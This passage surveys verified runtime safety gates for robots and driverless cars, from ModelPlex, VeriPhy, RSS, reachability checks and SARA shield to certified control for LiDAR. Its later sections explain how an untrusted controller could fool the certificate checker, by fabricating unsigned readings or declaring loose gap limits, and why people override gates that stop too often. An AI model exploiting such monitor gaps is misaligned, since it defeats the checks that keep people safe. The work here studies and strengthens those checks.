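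Running the model alongside the robot's software would be too slow, because the model is a program full of differential equations and open choices. KeYmaera X therefore does most of the computation in advance. It starts with the statement "some run of the model leads from these values to those values" and works through the model step by step until only arithmetic on the values remains. It also proves that any values that pass the arithmetic test satisfy the original statement. Since every run of the model is safe, the safety proof covers any command that passes.

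The command test compares the robot's data just before and just after the planner runs. For passive safety, the obstacle's measured speed must be at most *V*, and the command must match one of the controller's three options. If the command is to accelerate, the new curve must fit the robot's current speed and the distance must meet the clearance condition. The planner must also leave the recorded position and speed unchanged. A planner that changed the robot's recorded position, so that an obstacle appeared farther away, would fail this part.

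A separate test compares one set of sensor readings with the next to check whether the motion in the model could account for the change. The test can fail if the robot skids or something pushes it.

If a command fails its test, the robot hasn't carried it out yet and is still in a state that the theorem covers, so the proved fallback is safe. If the movement fails its test, the robot has already moved in a way that the model doesn't allow. Mitsch and Platzer can then guarantee a safe fallback only if they know a limit on how far reality may depart from the model. Without such a limit, their method detects the departure at the next sensor reading, and the fallback is the best the robot can do.

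Suppose the example robot is just over 0.795 m from a wall, and a wet floor has cut its braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², but nobody has updated the model. The gate lets the robot accelerate. A tenth of a second later it is moving at 1.6 m/s with 0.64 m left, and it brakes. After another tenth of a second the model predicts a speed of 1.4 m/s, but the actual speed is 1.5 m/s, so a test comparing the two fails. The robot is already braking as hard as it can, and it hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. If the engineer had allowed for half-strength brakes in the model, the gate would have required 1.44 m and the robot would have stopped in time.

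### From the model to machine code

A test that is correct on paper can still fail when it runs on a chip, because of rounding errors or a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) is an automatic chain of tools that extends the safety proof to the machine code.

The chain starts with a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. VeriPhy uses this model to generate a loop that serves as the gate, which Bohrer and colleagues call a sandbox. On each pass, the sandbox gets a command from the untrusted controller, tests it, and substitutes the fallback if the command fails. It then sends the result to the motors, reads the sensors, and tests the movement. KeYmaera X proves that every run of this loop is safe.

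That proof is about exact real numbers, but the robot's processor works with 32-bit integers. VeriPhy therefore stores each quantity as a lower and an upper limit, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the limits are too far apart to show whether a command is safe, the sandbox uses the fallback. Rounding can therefore make it reject a safe command but not accept an unsafe one. Bohrer and colleagues proved this step in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL.

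The sandbox then becomes a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has its own machine-checked proof. The compiler turns the program into instructions for ARM or x64 processors, which are used in most phones and PCs. A third prover, HOL4, checks the proofs for this last stage.

To avoid relying on KeYmaera X alone, Bohrer and colleagues made it export its proofs to a separate checker, whose method they had proved sound. The checker takes 6.5 seconds on their robot example. The safety guarantee still depends on trusting the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines of code), definitions translated by hand from one to the other, and the software that solves the arithmetic. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller can't write to the sandbox's memory and that the sensor and motor drivers work correctly.

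### The robot experiments

Bohrer and colleagues tried the result on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer, with a top speed of 25 cm/s. Because the robot is so slow, they treated it as able to stop instantly and used a much simpler rule than the clearance conditions above. It may drive at any speed as long as the distance ahead is at least its maximum speed multiplied by *ε*. For intervals of up to 0.22 seconds, that distance is 5.5 cm.

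The real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed, so the researchers built this distance into the sensor reading. The laser sensor can be wrong by up to 3 cm, so they added a margin of about that size. Both corrections are sensible, but the proof does not cover them. The verified program treats each reading it receives as exact.

The movement test checks only that the robot has enough room left to hold its speed until the next decision is due. At 25 cm/s, with 0.12 seconds to go, that is 3 cm. The program doesn't compare the robot's path with the exact path in the model, because every small sensor error would then raise an alarm. An obstacle could jump half a metre closer between two readings, and the test would still pass if 3 cm remained. A pass therefore means that the safety argument still applies, even if the model doesn't accurately describe what just happened.

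In the experiments, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. The researchers tested one controller that behaved correctly and another designed to jump to top speed near the obstacle, which the sandbox overruled. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The robot followed an obstacle that moved away and stopped before reaching one that approached.

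In simulation, small sensor errors raised no alarm, but large errors and a malicious obstacle each made the movement test fail. It is unclear how those runs ended. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but a figure caption refers to a collision caused by the environment.

The experiments are good evidence that the checks run fast enough to be practical. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance sensor through a Python driver. The experiments are weaker evidence about safety, because the robot was slow and drove in a straight line, the researchers planted the fault themselves, and they plotted example runs without giving failure rates. VeriPhy also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a robot that controls its acceleration, but Bohrer and colleagues tested only the simpler robot on hardware. According to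 the project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the group followed this with a 2019 safety net for ground robots that drive between waypoints, and with a new mathematical foundation that supports more kinds of model.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to road traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Its rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. A car that follows them should never cause an accident, though another car may still hit it.

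For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

*vρ* + *Aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *Aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f)

where *v*, *A* and *b* describe the rear car as before, *ρ* is its response time, *v*_f is the speed of the car in front and *b*_f is the hardest that car can brake. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. If the car in front is stationary, the last term vanishes and the formula is the same as the clearance for a fixed obstacle in Mitsch and colleagues, with *ρ* in place of *ε*.

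The two approaches treat moving obstacles differently. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². RSS requires a gap of about 40 m, because it assumes that the front car keeps going forwards and can't stop instantly. The passive-safety condition requires about 180 m, because it allows for a front car that turns round instantly and drives at the rear car at full speed. The larger gap may suit a robot among pedestrians, but it would make a motorway unusable.

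RSS also assigns blame differently from passive safety, where the main question is whether the robot was moving at the time of the collision. A moving car can be blameless under RSS. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has the response time *ρ* to react and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If it does so and another car still hits it from behind, the other driver is at fault.

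Like the clearance conditions, the RSS formula can serve as a gate's safety property. But Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wrote their proofs for human readers, and their rules have no equivalent of ModelPlex's test on movement, which could reveal that the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes. The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed braking, falling from 40 m to 22 m in the example if the rear car can count on 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

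## Verifying each movement before it starts, and what happens on refusal

The clearance conditions and the RSS formula each reduce safety to a single distance worked out in advance. A single distance isn't enough for an arm with six joints that reaches past somebody's shoulder, or for a car at a junction where a van may or may not turn. For these cases, Matthias Althoff and his colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, use online verification, in which the robot's computer checks that each movement is safe just before the robot makes it. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives at Carnegie Mellon University that used an early form of this method.

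### Checking a movement together with its ending

The check relies on reachable sets, each of which contains every state that a person, vehicle or robot could get into within a given time. To compute one for a person, the software starts from the measured position, adds the measurement error, and adds the distance the person could cover in that time at an assumed top speed. The household humanoid had to allow 0.8 m for a person's movement in half a second, and this becomes 0.85 m if its camera may be wrong by 5 cm. Nobody can compute exact reachable sets for most systems, so the software computes slightly larger ones. The extra size can make the gate refuse a safe movement but can't make it accept an unsafe one.

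Reachable sets grow quickly. A car that may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² could be anywhere on a 5 m stretch after one second, and on a 20 m stretch after two. A robot that had to prove its whole route clear of every reachable set would rarely start moving.

Online verification requires much less. The planner, which may be a learned model, proposes a route. The gate takes only the next piece of that route and adds an ending, such as braking to a halt. It then computes the space the robot would occupy during both and compares this with the space others could occupy at the same times. If the two never overlap, the robot carries out the piece. Meanwhile, the gate checks the following piece with a new ending. If that check fails, the robot carries out the last ending that passed.

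This keeps the robot safe at every step, by induction. At the start the robot is standing still, and its verified ending is to stay there. Suppose that at some step the robot is following a verified piece with a verified ending. If the next check passes, the robot moves on to a new piece that also has a verified ending. If the check fails, or the computer doesn't finish it in time, the robot carries out the ending it already has. In both cases the robot has a verified ending at the next step.

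The stopping maneuver from the previous plan stays valid because the reachable sets extend to the moment the robot comes to rest. For example, a reachable set computed at nine o'clock includes a forklift's possible turn into the aisle. If the forklift does turn, the robot stops as planned and the proof still holds, whereas a proof that the aisle was clear at nine would be useless.

The argument requires a safe ending to exist when the gate is first switched on. If an engineer switched it on in a car already doing 100 km/h two metres behind a lorry, there might be no safe ending, and the induction would then have no base case. The ending must also leave the robot in a state where it can remain. Under passive safety, an arm that has stopped completely counts as safe even if someone then walks into it. A car must either stop in a suitable place or keep a safe distance behind the vehicle in front.

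### Test drives and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff describe a version for cars in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The planner considers only what other road users will most likely do, which makes the ride comfortable, while the gate accounts for everything the traffic rules permit them to do. The gate finds the latest point on the planned route from which the car can still reach safety, then computes the manoeuvre that gets it there, which may be braking or swerving into another lane.

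The researchers ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. For one of them, they wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and weaved, and put a foam dummy car in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the dummy, until the gate's ending took over and stopped it just in front. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder because it could wait longer to swerve than to brake. The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. In these demonstrations, however, the researchers simulated the other car's and a pedestrian's movements, so the BMW's sensors didn't have to track them.

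To see how often the gate would interfere in ordinary traffic, the researchers also recorded four drives of 17 km in and around Munich, with a person at the wheel, and ran the checks afterwards. They report the drive with the most refusals, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) led to a refusal. Pek and Althoff examined every refusal by hand and judged 47 justified and 54 false.

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Judgement |
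|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road | 3 | Justified |
| The gate didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 | False |
| The software failed to find an ending that existed | 14 | False |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | False |

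A passenger would probably judge more of the refusals false, because in the 18 uncertain cases the car would have slowed down for no visible reason. But the 101 refusals would have caused fewer than 101 interruptions. The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so the gate made four or five checks a second, and one traffic situation could cause several refusals in a row. For example, all seven refusals at the edge of the map came from one parked-car manoeuvre. The longest false intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

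Predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and planning the ending took 16.1. At the drive's mean speed of about 12 m/s, the car travels less than half a metre in that time. The computation grows with the number of road users nearby, so these averages don't guarantee that the computer will finish in time in a crowded square. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff run a quick, coarse check first and refine it if time remains. The coarse check finishes in time but is more likely to stop the car unnecessarily.

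The safety property here is legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines as the car causing no accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. This is narrower than a guarantee that the car never crashes. In tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to a language model's driving decisions and computes fail-safe endings in parallel.

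### Robot arms beside people

People move less predictably than cars, and they work much closer to the robot. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, adapted the method to an arm whose controller learns by trial and error. In their example, the controller chooses a new target five times a second and the gate checks the motion 250 times a second, so the gate can stop the arm partway through a motion that was safe when the controller chose it. The software encloses each arm link and each part of the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap.

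This gate makes sure that the arm has stopped before anyone can touch it, which rules out useful work such as handing over a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training such robots, therefore added a mode in which the arm may touch a person after slowing to 5 mm/s, though handovers at that speed are tedious.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed speed with a limit on the energy of a possible impact in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. Their gate, SARA shield, accepts a movement if the reachable sets of the arm and the person don't overlap, or if the arm's energy would be within the limit wherever they do. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool, and whether the arm could clamp the person against a table or another part of the arm. For a tool with an edge, the limit at the person's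 hand is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away and 0.02 joules if the arm could clamp it.

Kinetic energy is *mv*²/2, so each energy limit sets a maximum speed for a given mass. In one of the researchers' tests, the arm struck with an effective mass of about 4.3 kg. At that mass, the 0.375-joule limit allows 0.42 m/s and the 0.02-joule limit allows only 0.10 m/s. A gate that couldn't rule out clamping would have to enforce the lower speed wherever contact was possible.

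To measure how much safety rules reduce a robot arm's work, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its own routine the arm would have completed beside these people under different safety rules. An arm with no safety rule scores 100%.

| Safety rule, with a blunt tool | Share of routine completed | Average time per check |
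|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms |
| Stop at the last moment before a possible contact | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

The results were similar on a real arm with people working beside it. SARA shield achieved 93.7% of the unrestricted motion, and stopping before contact achieved 55.9%. These figures don't show how many movements the gate interrupted, since an arm can lose the same amount of time in many short slowdowns or one long stop. The 0.25 m/s limit, which comes from an industrial standard, is slower than SARA shield. It is also less safe, because even a light robot can cut someone at that speed with a sharp tool.

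The researchers also made the arm strike a force sensor five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand for these tests, so the result confirms that the arm slows down enough when it has the person's correct position. The proof also assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s and that nobody adds to the impact by moving into the arm, but a person snatching at a falling component may violate both assumptions.

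A newer version of the gate, described in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), uses conformal prediction instead of a reachable set to predict where a person will be. This statistical method uses past data to draw a region that will contain the person with a chosen probability. The region can be much smaller than a reachable set, which allows for every possible movement, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on new people behaving like those in the data.

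### Backup controllers and barrier functions

The idea of pairing an untrusted controller with a simple, trustworthy backup predates online verification. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while the machine stays in a region from which a simple controller can recover. When the machine is about to leave that region, a switch transfers control to the simple controller. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

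Engineers work out the recovery region before deployment, so the Simplex switch has little to compute while the machine runs. The backup is also a controller that reacts to gusts and bumps, whereas the verified ending in Pek and Althoff's method is a specific path that the car must follow closely. But the region is hard to compute in advance for unknown surroundings, so cars in traffic need new checks as they drive.

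SOTER, a programming framework that Ankush Desai and colleagues published in 2019, extends Simplex to robots with many software components. For each component, the programmer supplies an advanced version, a safe version and a rule for switching between them. If any command could make the robot unsafe within the next two decision periods, the switch activates the safe version. It returns control to the advanced version only once the robot has reached a smaller, safer region, so that the two versions don't alternate at the boundary. In long simulations, some drones still crashed because the operating system didn't run the safe version soon enough after the switch, so the trusted base has to include scheduling.

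The gatekeeper method of Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (unrelated to ARIA's gatekeeper) is the closest to online verification. The software simulates the robot following its planner for a while and then switching to a backup controller. It tries different switching times and commits to the latest one that keeps the robot safe and brings it to a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely. If no switching time works, the robot keeps its previous commitment. The induction argument is the same as before, and *Planning to Stop* notes that gatekeeper's guarantee likewise holds only under stated assumptions.

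When one of these gates refuses a command, the robot does something else instead. A control barrier function makes it possible to alter the command and keep as much of it as is safe. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The gate then allows only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but the closer it is, the more slowly it must approach. If the condition always holds, *h* is at least *h*(0)e^(−*γt*) after *t* seconds, which never falls below zero.

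For most robots, the state changes at a rate of *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. The condition then becomes

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*)

This is linear in *u*, so a small computer can find the permitted command closest to the requested one hundreds of times a second.

Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly and must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall at distance *D*. With *h* = *D* − 0.5 and *γ* = 1 per second, the condition limits its speed towards the wall to *D* − 0.5 metres per second. If the planner commands 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.8 m/s at a distance of 1.3 m and to 0.4 m/s at 0.9 m. The robot slows gradually towards a stop at the boundary, whereas a Simplex switch would let it continue at 1.2 m/s and then brake hard.

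A real robot can't change its speed instantly, so *h* has to allow for braking. One suitable choice is *D* − *v*²/(2*b*), which is positive exactly when the invariant of Mitsch and colleagues holds. Braking at the full rate *b* keeps this *h* constant, so at least one permitted command always exists. A function with that property is much harder to find for an arm or a humanoid with limits on every joint. Without one, the robot may reach a state where no available command satisfies the filter's condition, so it still needs a fallback. A filter can also leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle, because the closest permitted command is always to wait.

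### Certified stopping in tight spaces

Such checks are easiest for round robots, which take up the same space whichever way they face. *Planning to Stop* deals with rectangular robots. The one in its main experiment measures 0.90 by 0.62 m, so its corners sweep a circle about 1.09 m across when it turns on the spot. It has to pass through a doorway, turn, and stop within 5 cm of a target, in a floor plan where doors are typically 0.9 m wide.

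The certificate must show that the robot's whole body stays clear of the walls, that the robot will come to rest inside the target area if it isn't interrupted, and that it can brake safely wherever the gate might interrupt it. The braking requirement is needed because a refusal can come halfway through the turn. The planner, GeoDiff, uses a failed check to improve its next attempt. If the robot would stop slightly outside the target, the software calculates how far to shift the end of the route and checks the new route from the beginning.

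GeoDiff certified 61 of 139 tasks within 15 seconds at the tighter tolerance, and 102 when the tolerance was 15 cm. With only 5 seconds, it certified 20 at the tighter tolerance. A conventional planner found routes for 119 of the tasks, but only 13 of these routes were certified after conversion into the required format. Some of the others may have been safe, since a refusal often means only that the software couldn't find a proof in time. Waiting 15 seconds for a proof at every doorway would make a robot impractical in a busy building.

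In separate simulations, a controller followed routes taken from certified plans but did not carry out the certified motions exactly, so the guarantee no longer applied. The robot collided twice in the runs with added disturbances.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is nearly always a good fallback for a slow cart. Benjumea and colleagues' inspection robot can wait in front of an obstacle until someone fetches it. But *Planning to Stop* points out that withholding a new command is safe only if the robot has a valid way to stop from its current state, and many robots don't have one.

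A small fixed-wing aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly, so its fallback might be to circle over clear ground. At 20 m/s and a 30-degree bank, the circle has a radius of about 71 m, and the battery limits how long the aircraft can keep circling. The verified fallback must therefore end in a landing, because otherwise the induction rests on a state that is safe only for the half-hour the battery lasts.

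A walking robot is unstable for much of every stride. In the standard simplified model of walking, a robot moving at speed *v* with its centre of mass at height *z* can come to rest by placing its foot

*v*√(*z*/*g*)

ahead of that centre, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is 0.30 m. A humanoid that freezes its joints in mid-stride never takes that step and topples over. Cutting power to the motors, the usual emergency measure for a factory arm, makes it collapse, perhaps onto the person the gate was protecting. Its fallback has to be one or more further steps onto ground that the gate has already checked.

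Researchers are starting to put filters on humanoids. In 2025 a group led from the California Institute of Technology added a barrier filter to the learned walking controller of a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. The filter adjusts the direction and speed commands sent to the controller, which still chooses the footsteps. Because the robot doesn't follow these commands exactly, the group used data from the real robot to model the errors. The filter limits the probability of hitting an obstacle but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't prove that the robot will stay upright.

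### The Cruise collision

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, so developers of driverless cars often program them to pull over after a fault or a minor crash. The industry calls this goal a minimal risk condition. This fallback injured someone in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7 mph before it stopped again. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

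Cruise told the federal road safety regulator in its recall report that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact but stay where it was after a frontal one. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, came to the same conclusion. It also found that a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view and that the software briefly detected them, but never identified or tracked her as a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

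Cruise didn't claim to have a proof gate, and a gate wouldn't necessarily have helped. A gate that checked the pull-over against the tracked road users would have found the way clear, because the pedestrian wasn't being tracked. The collision also undermined any induction argument, because the safety of a verified ending depends on the car having touched nobody. After an unexplained impact, a gate should discard its earlier endings and require new evidence, including about the space under the car, before the car moves.

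A car that stays put after every bump, as that rule requires, will sometimes block an ambulance or stand in fast traffic after a trivial scrape. Staying put is still the better default here, mainly because other drivers can see a stationary car and steer round it, while a person trapped underneath can't get out of the way if it moves.

### Why people switch gates off

False stops give people a reason to remove the gate. Suppose a gate checks a robot's movements five times a second during an eight-hour shift, or 144,000 times in total. If it wrongly refuses one in a thousand and each refusal causes a separate stop, there will be 144 false stops, or about one every three minutes. If a real hazard occurs once per shift, staff will see 144 false stops for each useful one. They will reasonably assume that the next stop is false too, and a supervisor with a production target will look for a way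 to override the gate. The gate is even harder to defend if the arm completes only 6.8% of its routine.

Uber's self-driving test programme made a similar trade-off. In March 2018 one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's developers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard. Whenever Uber's software was driving, Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

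Engineers can reduce false stops without switching anything off, but the usual ways change what the proof covers. A smaller safety margin turns some false stops into false passes. Slowing a robot arm before stopping it helps, but only if gentle contact is acceptable. In Pek and Althoff's recorded drive, adding right-of-way rules to the gate could have prevented up to 33 of the 54 false refusals. The car would drive more smoothly past a van waiting to turn, but the proof would no longer cover the case where the van's driver fails to give way.

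## Certificates supplied by the untrusted controller

Right-of-way rules don't protect a road user that the car has failed to detect, such as the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi. The car gates described so far rely on the perception software to report what is nearby, so that software is part of the trusted base, and it is a weak point. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of nearly 160,000 cases in which a self-driving system disengaged. Perception errors directly caused 21% of these and may have contributed to another 53%.

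*Certified Control for Self‑Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to remove perception from the trusted base. The car's main controller must submit evidence that the road ahead is clear, and a small checker examines that evidence. Jackson and colleagues built a version for a model car, which is probably the closest anyone has come to proof-carrying code on a vehicle.

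### Three demands on a monitor

Jackson and colleagues want a runtime monitor for a car to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, so it makes few false stops. A sensitive monitor makes few false passes, which means that in a wide range of ordinary conditions it prevents the accidents it could prevent, rather than only reducing the force of the collision.

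They argue that a conventional monitor, which reads the sensors itself, can't meet all three demands on a road. Suppose the monitor uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In a snowfall, many pulses bounce off nearby flakes. If the monitor brakes when more than 10% of the readings are closer than the stopping distance, it misses a motorcycle that covers 8% of the view. If the threshold is low enough to catch the motorcycle, the monitor also stops the car for snow on an empty road. A program that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but somebody would have to verify it. Cameras make this harder because they generally need neural networks, and nobody can write down exactly what such a network should recognise.

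Each existing system fails to meet at least one requirement. Automatic emergency braking may brake too late, so it isn't sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only by relying on the car's full perception software, which nobody can verify.

This is a judgement about how hard perception is, and Jackson and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. It also doesn't apply everywhere. Bohrer and colleagues' small robot arguably met all three demands at 25 cm/s on a clear floor, where a single laser distance measurement was enough.

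### What the controller has to submit

The checker in certified control doesn't interpret the scene. It receives a certificate with up to three parts:

- the proposed action, such as driving on at the current speed
- some sensor readings, each signed by the sensor so that the controller can't alter it
- where necessary, an interpretation of the readings, such as the position of the lane lines

If the checker rejects the certificate, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop, according to MIT CSAIL's project web page, *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

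LiDAR readings make good evidence because each has a direct physical meaning. If a pulse came back from 12 m away, nothing solid was in its path up to that point. If enough of these paths run close together, they leave no room for a large obstacle. The controller chooses which readings to send, so it can leave out those caused by snowflakes. The checker doesn't have to check how the controller identified them, because leaving out a reading can only create a gap in the evidence.

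The LiDAR certificate arranges its points in horizontal rows. The checker projects them onto an upright rectangle that spans the lane at the car's stopping distance, and makes three checks. The distance check requires every point to be at least as far away as the stopping distance. The spread check requires each row to span the lane, and the rows together to reach from the top of the rectangle to the bottom. The density check limits the gaps between neighbouring points in a row and between neighbouring rows, and how far a point may lie above or below the stated height of its row.

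In *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis about the same prototype, Richmond (2020) considers whether a controller could hide a mailbox that is too close to the car. If the certificate includes any readings from the mailbox, the distance check fails. If it omits them all, the gap makes the density check fail. If it covers only the clear part of the lane, the spread check fails. Passing these checks would therefore require fabricated readings, which the signatures should prevent.

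### Which obstacles the checks rule out

Suppose the stopping distance is 10 m, neighbouring points in a row may be at most 10 cm apart, rows may be at most 30 cm apart, and a point may lie up to 5 cm above or below its row's stated height. Any stretch of a row longer than 10 cm contains at least one point, so an obstacle wider than 10 cm and tall enough to reach a row must block at least one pulse. But every pulse in the certificate travelled at least 10 m, so no such obstacle can be closer than that.

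The obstacle is certain to reach a row only if it is more than 40 cm tall, because points in the upper row may be 5 cm too high and points in the lower row 5 cm too low.

| Obstacle just under 10 m away | Width | Height | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 25 cm | 100 cm | Yes |
| Standing child | 30 cm | 100 cm | Yes |
| Signpost | 6 cm | 200 cm | No, it may fit between the points in every row |
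| Tyre lying flat | 60 cm | 20 cm | No, it may fit between two rows |
| Car-park barrier arm | 300 cm | 10 cm | No, it may fit between two rows |

A certificate can pass all the checks while the last three are there, though the car may still detect them. The pulses spread out from a single point, so the gaps between them are smaller closer to the car. A gap that is 10 cm wide at 10 m is 6 cm wide at 6 m, and from there on the signpost must block a pulse. If the car needs the whole 10 m to stop but starts braking at 6 m, it hits the post at about 63% of its original speed.

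Richmond reports that one possible setting on the real scanner would rule out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, and at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At 96 m, that setting would rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle.

The vertical gaps between scan rows are a bigger problem. The scanner, a Velodyne Puck, has 16 rows set 2 degrees apart. That leaves a gap of 13 cm at 3.7 m but about 3.4 m at 96 m, more than twice the height of an ordinary car. The controller can send more points from each row to narrow the gaps between points, but it can't move the rows closer together. Motorway driving would need a scanner with much more closely spaced rows.

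### What the proofs cover

The checker is 32 lines of Python. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that it accepts a certificate only if all the checks hold, using an invariant for each loop. They then had to show that the checks rule out obstacles, which depends on the fact about rows used above, that any stretch longer than the permitted gap contains a point. They proved this fact on paper for any number of points. They also ran Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical formulas, for every number of points from 3 to 99, and it found none.

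Z3 checked only a single line of points. Jackson and colleagues extended the result to the whole lane in one sentence, which appears to contain a mistake. They add the permitted deviation from a row's height only once, which in the example rules out anything taller than 35 cm. But a 38 cm box could fit between two rows that deviate in opposite directions. Adding the deviation twice corrects the error, which a machine check of the complete argument would probably have found.

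The hand proof also covers only the source code, whereas VeriPhy's proofs extend to the machine code. It assumes that the certificate contains the right types of data, which Python doesn't enforce, so Jackson and colleagues expect a production version to use a stricter language.

The published checker also takes the stopping distance, the lane's edges and the permitted gaps from the certificate without checking them. A malicious controller could declare 3 m gaps acceptable and submit hardly any evidence. A real gate would have to set these values itself. Richmond describes a version with the stopping distance and the lane's size fixed in the software.

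The controller has 2,162 lines, nearly 70 times as many as the checker. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of them, so the researchers wrote only 98 lines to produce certificates. The comparison is still reasonable, because a conventional monitor that filtered out snow would also require trusting similar libraries, and a production controller would be far larger. Richmond counted 82 lines in an earlier checker. The team later required the controller to sort the points before sending them, which left the checker with less to do and made the proof almost trivial.

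### Confetti, cables and missing signatures

The researchers tested the LiDAR certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti-like paper in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the paper, and the checker accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller to also discard readings from thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. This left gaps in the rows, so the checker rejected the certificate.

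These tests show that one checker can ignore snow and still catch a badly tuned filter, but the researchers report no error rates, so it is unclear how often the checker makes mistakes. The car also couldn't measure its speed accurately, so the software assumed it was always travelling at top speed.

The check is fast. On one recorded scan, Richmond's controller reduced more than 25,000 points to about 70, and the checker took 0.6 milliseconds on a laptop. The scanner produces a new scan every 50 milliseconds.

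Signing is essential to the design, but the software on the car didn't include it. Richmond and her collaborators tried signatures only in a separate simulation, where the fastest method signed and checked 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. The cable test is therefore evidence of protection against a faulty controller but not a malicious one, which could have invented 70 distant points that the checker on the car would have accepted.

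### Checking lane lines

Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane-following, which is harder because a painted line is a social convention and a single pixel gives little information about the physical world. The certificate contains the camera image, a curve for each lane line, and the settings needed to compare the curves with the image. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on an American freeway). It then uses standard image-processing methods to test whether the curves match markings in the image.

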